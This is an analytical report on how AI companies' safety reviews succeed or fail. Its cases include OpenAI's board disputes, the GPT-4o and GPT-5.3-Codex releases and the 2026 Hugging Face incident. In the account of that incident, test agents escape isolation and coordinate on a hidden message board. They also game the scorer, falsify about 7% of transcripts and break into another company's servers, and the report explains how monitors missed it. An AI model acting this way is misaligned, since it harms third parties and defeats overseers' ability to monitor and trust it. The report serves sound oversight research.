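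An early version of GPT-4 reached the public before the safety board had reviewed it. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased model. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

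Microsoft at first denied this. In an early version of the article, which the NZ Herald republished, a spokesman said that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models. He reversed himself after publication, and Roose added to the article that Microsoft had done "more research" and found that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

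This is the firmest case on record of a company bypassing its own review, because Microsoft confirmed the central fact. The review failed because the board didn't get the chance to evaluate the model before the trial, and the approval requirement didn't stop the people running it. Nobody has suggested that the board's members couldn't understand the model. The later approval does little to make up for this, since users had already used the model by then and a refusal would have meant telling a partner to undo something it had already done.

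If the spokesman's mistake was honest, then nearly two years later Microsoft could not easily tell whether one of its products had gone through safety review. A small trial is easy to overlook because the engineers running it may not think of it as a release.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's board of directors had authority over the joint safety board but relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to report that board's decisions. In November 2023 four directors dismissed him. One of them, Helen Toner, later said on a podcast that he had made oversight difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases "outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). She said he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

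The most specific allegation appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. It recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the body had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the Indian trial.

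A second allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12*, also working from Hagey's account, that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused the model from joint review. The company's head lawyer denied saying this. The story was one of dozens that another director, Ilya Sutskever, had collected, largely with screenshots from Murati's messages. thezvi is a harsh critic of Altman but thinks that skipping the review was "not crazy" and objects mainly to the false account of the lawyer's opinion.

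Toner also complained that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, but this charge is weaker. Developers had been able to use the underlying model for months, and people inside OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so a chief executive might honestly have thought it too minor to mention to the board. A report of three approvals when there was only one is much harder to explain, although it could have been an honest mistake if the two unapproved changes were still under review.

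OpenAI's reply did not directly address the approvals. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that took over, pointed to a law firm's review, which had concluded that the old directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. That conclusion is compatible with the directors' statement that they had stopped trusting him, and it does not settle whether he told them the truth about the safety reviews.

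The dispute reached a jury in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the board had come to doubt what Altman said, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance whom the lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the lawyers could prove their claims.

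Microsoft's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He was surely right, because a director with a doctorate in virology would have been just as helpless as any other if the chief executive misreported what the safety board had approved.

The directors were poorly informed, but they had strong formal authority, since they could dismiss the chief executive. When they did, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back with a largely new board. The old directors had explained themselves badly, which lost them support they might have kept. Even so, a board that can't dismiss an executive without losing the company has less power than its bylaws suggest. The same could be true of a committee with the power to delay an important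 launch.

### One week for GPT-4o

Reviewers can also lose influence when every step is followed but the launch date leaves too little time for the work. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, soon after adopting its first Preparedness Framework, which required tests for catastrophic risks. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had to complete those tests in about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. Some employees complained that invitations to the launch party went out before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

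OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were complete and sufficient, but had not been done in the best way. The results do not suggest that a catastrophe was close. In the safety document it published that August, OpenAI rated the model low in three of four risk areas and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Its framework at the time allowed it to release a medium-risk model.

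So the decision may have been right even if the process was poor. But a hurried test is more likely to miss something, and the score doesn't show that the test was hurried. An expert reviewer might have asked for another two weeks, though the staff who complained evidently thought the company would not have moved the launch. The pressure doesn't seem to have eased afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the company called unfair.

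### Objections that changed little

Google released the chatbot Bard in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. Two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked new products against the company's published AI principles, had recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard still made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the New York Times reported that April. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from the reviewers' assessment and played down the risks.

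Gennai disputed part of this. She said reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate.

Even by her account, the reviewers were not allowed to recommend against launching the product in their own assessment. Executives who read only the corrected version would not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. That would be a problem even if she was correcting errors, as a manager may, and understood the risks better than the reviewers did. Publishing the reviewers' reports beside the company's own, as Anthropic did for its pilot sabotage report, would have preserved the disagreement.

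OpenAI's wellbeing advisers were in a weaker position from the start. In October 2025 the company appointed a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology, and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. On the same day Altman announced that verified adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when they discussed it in January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks.

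The council had no vote, so its objection was not binding. Even so, OpenAI missed the December 2025 release date that Altman had promised for the feature. In March 2026 the company postponed it again, citing higher priorities, and the Financial Times reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The advisers may have contributed to the delay, but so may investors, staff and the difficulty of checking ages. Companies seldom credit their critics when they change plans, so the influence of a purely advisory body is hard to measure.

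A clearer conflict arose at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2019 Axon accepted advice from its AI ethics board, made up of outside experts, not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools, although the board had urged it not to.

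Nine members of Axon's board resigned. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had by then paused the project, and he said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation. The members thus won through public protest the pause they had failed to win through a vote. However, a reviewer can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics. The experts on Axon's board understood policing and its technology well but had no way to make the company wait.

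In 2019, Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council nine days after announcing it. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google said that the council could not function as intended in the current environment. This case differs from a company overriding its internal reviewers because the council was external and the dispute was over its membership, though critics often cite it as evidence that companies won't tolerate oversight.

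The council never reviewed anything, so nobody learned whether it was competent to do so or whether Google would have listened. It collapsed because the company had chosen its members without deciding whom they should represent. A panel of microbiologists reviewing biosecurity might avoid this problem, since people are less likely to expect them to represent the public, but a panel asked to judge how much risk the public should bear would still face it.

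### The teams OpenAI dissolved

Review committees rely on evidence from specialist staff, whom OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Fortune later reported that the team never received this. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Roose reported that Leike had publicly written that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

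OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can, and was especially concerned that a few companies would control most of it. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in the Musk trial that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs inside the company. She found none that would let her continue the work and left, according to Piedmont Exedra. She doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission without that work. She also said the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

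Dissolving the teams did not remove a veto, because neither was a review body or had a say over releases. A company may also have good reasons to put safety researchers next to the engineers who build the models. But a committee that needs an independent opinion on loss of control may then have to ask people who work for the product's managers. Leike's complaint and the missing computing power suggest that the Superalignment team was losing arguments about resources before it lost its experts.

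The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, is partly about whether "disbanded" is the right word. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added the company's denial. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

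Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI could answer that Jain does, and that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) exists to combine the teams' work. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, when its head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a job on healthcare. A spokesperson said then that preparedness work was spread across several teams and that the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, handled all the governance.

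Splitting the work by subject may improve competence if biologists end up managing biology tests, but it makes it easier to miss dangers that span two subjects, such as a model that is moderately good at both hacking and AI research. The turnover seems the more serious problem, because it leaves a committee little time to learn whose judgment to trust. Candela had taken over only in July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry.

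### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information, and that some of it may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

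None of the three is known to have sat on a review body, but they worked on the evidence that such bodies use. Wang co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of the company's newest models was becoming harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for the nonprofit evaluator METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment.

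They set out their side in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak believes he acted within his mandate and the company's policies as they stood. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along.
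- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

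They also deny leaking a story to The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and say OpenAI never asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

OpenAI rejects their version. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust and gave no details. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

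The researchers' account is much more specific, which counts in its favour, but employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. The three cases may also have different explanations. Wang's own account describes a breach of confidentiality, however innocent, and no argument about safety. Korbak and Balesni's dispute with OpenAI is about whether the rules were as clear as the company says or still unsettled, as the researchers say. Someone with access to the policies in force that summer and the messages in question might resolve it fairly quickly. The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to do this because it can require reports from OpenAI's management.

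The dismissals' effect on independence depends only partly on who is right. If staff can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired, they will have fewer of these conversations and avoid some that the company would have welcomed. California's whistleblower rules offer limited help because they do not cover warnings to an outside evaluator such as METR. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful even if all three dismissals were justified.

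### A safeguard that depended on one clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity capability. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

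OpenAI says the group misread the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company argues the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the SAG.

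OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, since a model that can write an attack but can't stay on task for more than a few steps is less likely to undermine its developers than one that can pursue a plan for days. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, said the clause did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also published its clarification alongside the model that the clause would have restricted under a broader reading, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the narrower one. The Midas Project argued that if the clause was honestly ambiguous, OpenAI should have amended the framework before the release.

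The factual claim is also poorly supported. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project noted that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Long-range autonomy is not one of the framework's three main risk areas, so OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule may not apply to it, but the same caution would have been a reason to add the safeguards.

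Unlike the reviewers at Google and Axon, the SAG was not overruled. It took part in the judgment that let the release go ahead, so more authority would not have changed the outcome. If that judgment was wrong, the likely causes are a lack of independence, because the company interpreted its own rule with a launch pending, and a lack of competence, because nobody had a good test. If OpenAI's reading of the rule is right, the only failure was in how the rule was worded. Nolan reports that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

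### Expertise or authority?

Sorting the cases by the four tests takes some judgment because one failure often causes another. The table's third column gives the test that seems to have mattered most in each case.

| Case | What happened | Main failure | Also in doubt | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial in India, 2022 | Microsoft started without the joint board's approval | Authority | Access | Microsoft confirmed it |
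| Reports to OpenAI's directors, 2022–23 | Altman allegedly misstated what the joint board had approved | Access | Authority | Former directors' accounts |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff had about a week for the tests | Authority | Access | OpenAI admits stress but denies cutting corners |
| Bard, 2023 | A manager removed the advice to block the release | Authority | Access | Manager disputes the interpretation |
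| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Advisers objected unanimously; OpenAI postponed it | Authority | None | Press reports |
| Axon's drones, 2022 | Company announced the project against its board's advice | Authority | None | Both sides agree on the main facts |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google dissolved it before it met | None of the four | All untested | Google confirmed it |
| Superalignment and AGI Readiness, 2024 | OpenAI dissolved both teams | Competence | Authority | Firm on the facts, disputed on the effect |
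| Preparedness team, 2026 | Separate leaders now own each risk | Competence, if any | Access | OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Three dismissals, 2026 | OpenAI removed staff who dealt with outsiders | Independence, if the researchers are right | Competence | Both sides disagree on the reasons |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI read a clause so that safeguards did not apply | Independence, if the critics are right | Competence | OpenAI denies a breach |

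Lack of authority was the main failure in five of the eleven cases, and lack of expertise in only two. The reviewers' ignorance didn't cause the trouble in any of those five. Google's reviewers and Axon's board reached a conclusion and were overruled. In the two cases where lack of expertise was the main failure, the company already had the experts but moved or lost them. Hiring more specialists would have done little about Bard or the trial in India.

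This count probably understates the importance of expertise. A reviewer overruled by a manager knows it and may tell a journalist, but a committee that misreads a biology test doesn't know it has made a mistake to report. The error would be discovered only if someone repeated the test or the harm occurred. Few of these disputes required much scientific knowledge, either. Anyone can form an opinion about erotic chatbots or armed drones in schools, but judging a disputed virology result would take far more expertise.

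The sample is also skewed towards OpenAI, which is involved in eight of the eleven cases. This may reflect its fame and the number of former employees willing to talk as much as its conduct. Speaking out can cost former staff money. When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI's standard exit papers required staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. He refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, Roose reported. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the requirement, but staff at other companies may face similar pressure.

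Successes are even harder to see. If a committee asks for better safeguards and the engineers add them, the product comes out a month later and nobody reports it. Even the joint safety board, which Kokotajlo remembered as rarely slowing anything down, may have been more effective than he suggests. If Toner is right that it had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, it had withheld approval from the other two. The public has heard of this only because Altman was accused of telling his directors otherwise.

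## What did the Hugging Face incident and the Astra decision show about OpenAI's review?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI made two decisions about dangerous models and published far more about them than companies usually do. On 7 July it restarted hacking tests after the models being tested had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems, and within a week the models had broken into another company. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, its next product, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The same safety framework was in force both times, so comparing the two decisions gives some evidence about when OpenAI's review works.

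### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI meant each *agent*, a copy of a model working on a task, to work alone and offline. But many agents found one another on an improvised message board, got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

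OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which is reasonable when the aim is to elicit a model's full ability. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

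Staff had several chances to notice the problem without those monitors, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
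| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and the tests restarted on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | They began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The people who responded on 5 July seem to have been good at handling a break-in. Within two days they had removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. But they had not changed the models or the exercises, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

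OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet its on-call staff had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The main failure was that this information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart, although a lack of expertise also played a part. OpenAI acknowledges that behaviour like the agents' does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

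Anyone reviewing the plan could have asked, without specialist knowledge, what a model trained to be persistent would do with days of computing time and a task it could not complete. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of the exercises might be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

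OpenAI published two assessments of its own performance on the same day in August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter summary, it admitted fault more plainly, writing that they "should have". OpenAI also learned of the breach late. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, not yet aware of its own role in the attack.

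### Who approved the tests?

The public record does not answer this. The technical report does not identify who approved testing the research model with reduced safeguards, who decided that the monitors did not have to run, or who allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. The only decision it attributes to anyone is the one on 27 June, when unnamed on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary.

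The report also does not say whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the research model before the breach. It mentions both bodies only in one closing paragraph, among the governance processes that reviewed the investigation and the repairs. In the 21 July notice that first disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls. A week later it added that it would take the matter to both bodies under the Preparedness Framework once its investigation was complete. These statements all describe review after the breach. They are consistent with there having been no earlier review, but they do not prove it.

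It isn't clear that the rules required a review. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and OpenAI first described the research model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But only a few staff used it, and it had no launch date to prompt a decision. The procedure also has a gap, because the SAG judges a model from its test results. Testing normally comes first, so the SAG has no say in how staff run the tests, which in this case caused the damage.

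*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, rightly complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. The report gives the minute when an agent obtained a password, but not why a person thought the tests could safely restart. The on-call staff may have had a good reason on 27 June, or they may have assumed that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test. These two possibilities would call for different remedies.

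Investigators with legal powers may eventually find out. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). European regulators may get less information. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never put on the market.

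### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of these agents. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack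 was outside their task, or unethical, but joined anyway.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified to show one action when they had taken another, which matters for anyone who reviews models from records of their behaviour. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

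OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, access to nine of its researchers and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing, but did not pay them a fee. The first visit was supposed to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back when they pointed out gaps in their data. By the end, they estimated that their data covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for the main week.

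They had to work within seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from the last week of that period. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too. The following subjects were outside their remit:

- the earlier misbehaviour in training, and how it arose
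- the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how well the safeguards worked
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs

The investigation therefore established almost nothing about the people supervising the models, though it established much about the models themselves. Nobody had asked the investigators to find out whether the SAG had seen the research model, so the investigation could not have revealed this. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the report's account of the company's decisions rests on OpenAI's word and whatever its paid advisers checked.

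The terms also limited the investigators' independence in some ways. OpenAI could remove any non-public information that went beyond the terms of the engagement, and it allowed only 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning that appeared in a private version. The investigators wrote that, apart from the cuts they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged in a footnote that evaluators can feel pressure even when they take no fee: they had known their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating cuts. They stand by their conclusions.

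There was also more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they caught late, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. OpenAI's own reviewers would face the same problem with an incident of this size.

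### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's revised rules target the points where its staff failed to act. They now require the company to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every reinforcement learning run and every test that involves tools. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

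The most important change affects what happens when staff are unsure. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a standard similar to the "cannot rule out" rule.

The rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. On-call staff correctly traced that day's alarm to agents using the message board, but judged that the test could go on. Under the new rule, a genuine alarm leads to a pause if the system ranks it as severe enough. The rule would have been less help in late May, when a team noticed the behaviour but apparently didn't pass the news on. OpenAI is adding a protocol for that situation, which will specify what behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond.

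The protocol will also "clarify decision rights", including who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. This suggests that those rights were unclear on 7 July. OpenAI said in August that much of this work was still under way, and it was also building a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answered a page. Until that exists, the rule depends on an engineer being willing to halt an expensive run, perhaps at night and after a week of false alarms.

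Neither the SAG nor the SSC has a role in the escalation steps that OpenAI has published. That is sensible in the first half hour of an incident, when a committee would be too slow. But OpenAI has not explained which incidents must go to the SAG afterwards, or whether the SAG must agree before a dangerous test restarts. If incidents don't have to be referred to the SAG, it might judge whether a model is safe to release without knowing how the model behaved in testing, unless someone chose to report it.

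### Was the research model already Critical?

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, several critics argued that the research model had already reached Critical, the highest level in the company's own framework. If it had, OpenAI's rules required the company to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode as saying the model "looks awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, reached the same view on what he called a plain reading. The model had worked by itself over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and combined previously unknown flaws.

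Johnson conceded that the wording leaves room for doubt. One of the two routes to a Critical rating requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and he was not sure that the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe kind, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Agents did gain such control over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but they used a flaw that was already public, so this does not show whether they could find one themselves.

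The critics have a better case under the other route, which requires a model to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI came close to conceding this when it wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The company could still reply that hundreds of agents pooling their work are not the same as one model, and that they had far more computing time than any customer gets. But under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to measure a model at its most powerful settings, and the "cannot rule out" rule meant it did not need proof to assign a Critical rating. It is hard to see how it could have ruled out that rating for a model that had just done this.

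OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with oversight from the SSC. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated as Critical, which implied that the research model never received the rating. OpenAI still went further than the rule required by stopping all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July. That dealt with the immediate danger but did not clarify what the threshold meant. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

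The critics also asked about the safeguards against misbehaviour required at the next level down, High, which was OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt from them because it lacked long-range autonomy, but Johnson pointed out that this argument could not apply to the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might answer that the safeguards are due only before large-scale internal use, and that use by a few researchers is not large-scale. But those researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues, and the danger seems to depend more on the number of agents than on the number of people who started them.

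### Slowing down Astra

OpenAI handled the Astra decision very differently. In early August, its tests and expert assessments beyond the benchmarks indicated a large advance in hacking ability. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and told the White House about the delay, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

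OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. By then Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack, and had done something similar with an operating system.

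OpenAI released Astra two days later with more protection than its earlier models had. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitors can stop a task if the model appears to be acting without authority. OpenAI also released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to ordinary customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking abilities.

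This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's internal review can work. Specialists produced alarming results, and the company acted on them before it was certain, even though this delayed its most valuable product. It had a written rule for what to do, and the results reached people who could apply it. In July the company employed many of the same experts, but on-call staff and incident managers made the decisions, with no comparable rule and only part of the information. The contrast suggests that the review of the research model failed more because of weak procedures than because of a lack of expertise.

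The pause is limited evidence about OpenAI's review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG pressed for the pause and the chief executive agreed, or whether executives decided and the SAG followed. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, with state attorneys general asking for its documents, and might not pause a model under less pressure. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had named the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down.

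The pause was also narrower than the word implies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and work on Astra that met the new requirements never stopped. This may well have complied with the framework, but OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whether the new requirements were the standard the framework calls for.

Some of the evidence for releasing Astra is weaker than it looks. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym exercises, with tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test closely follows the previous incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may be different. The release also depends partly on monitoring, which OpenAI had found less reliable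 for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

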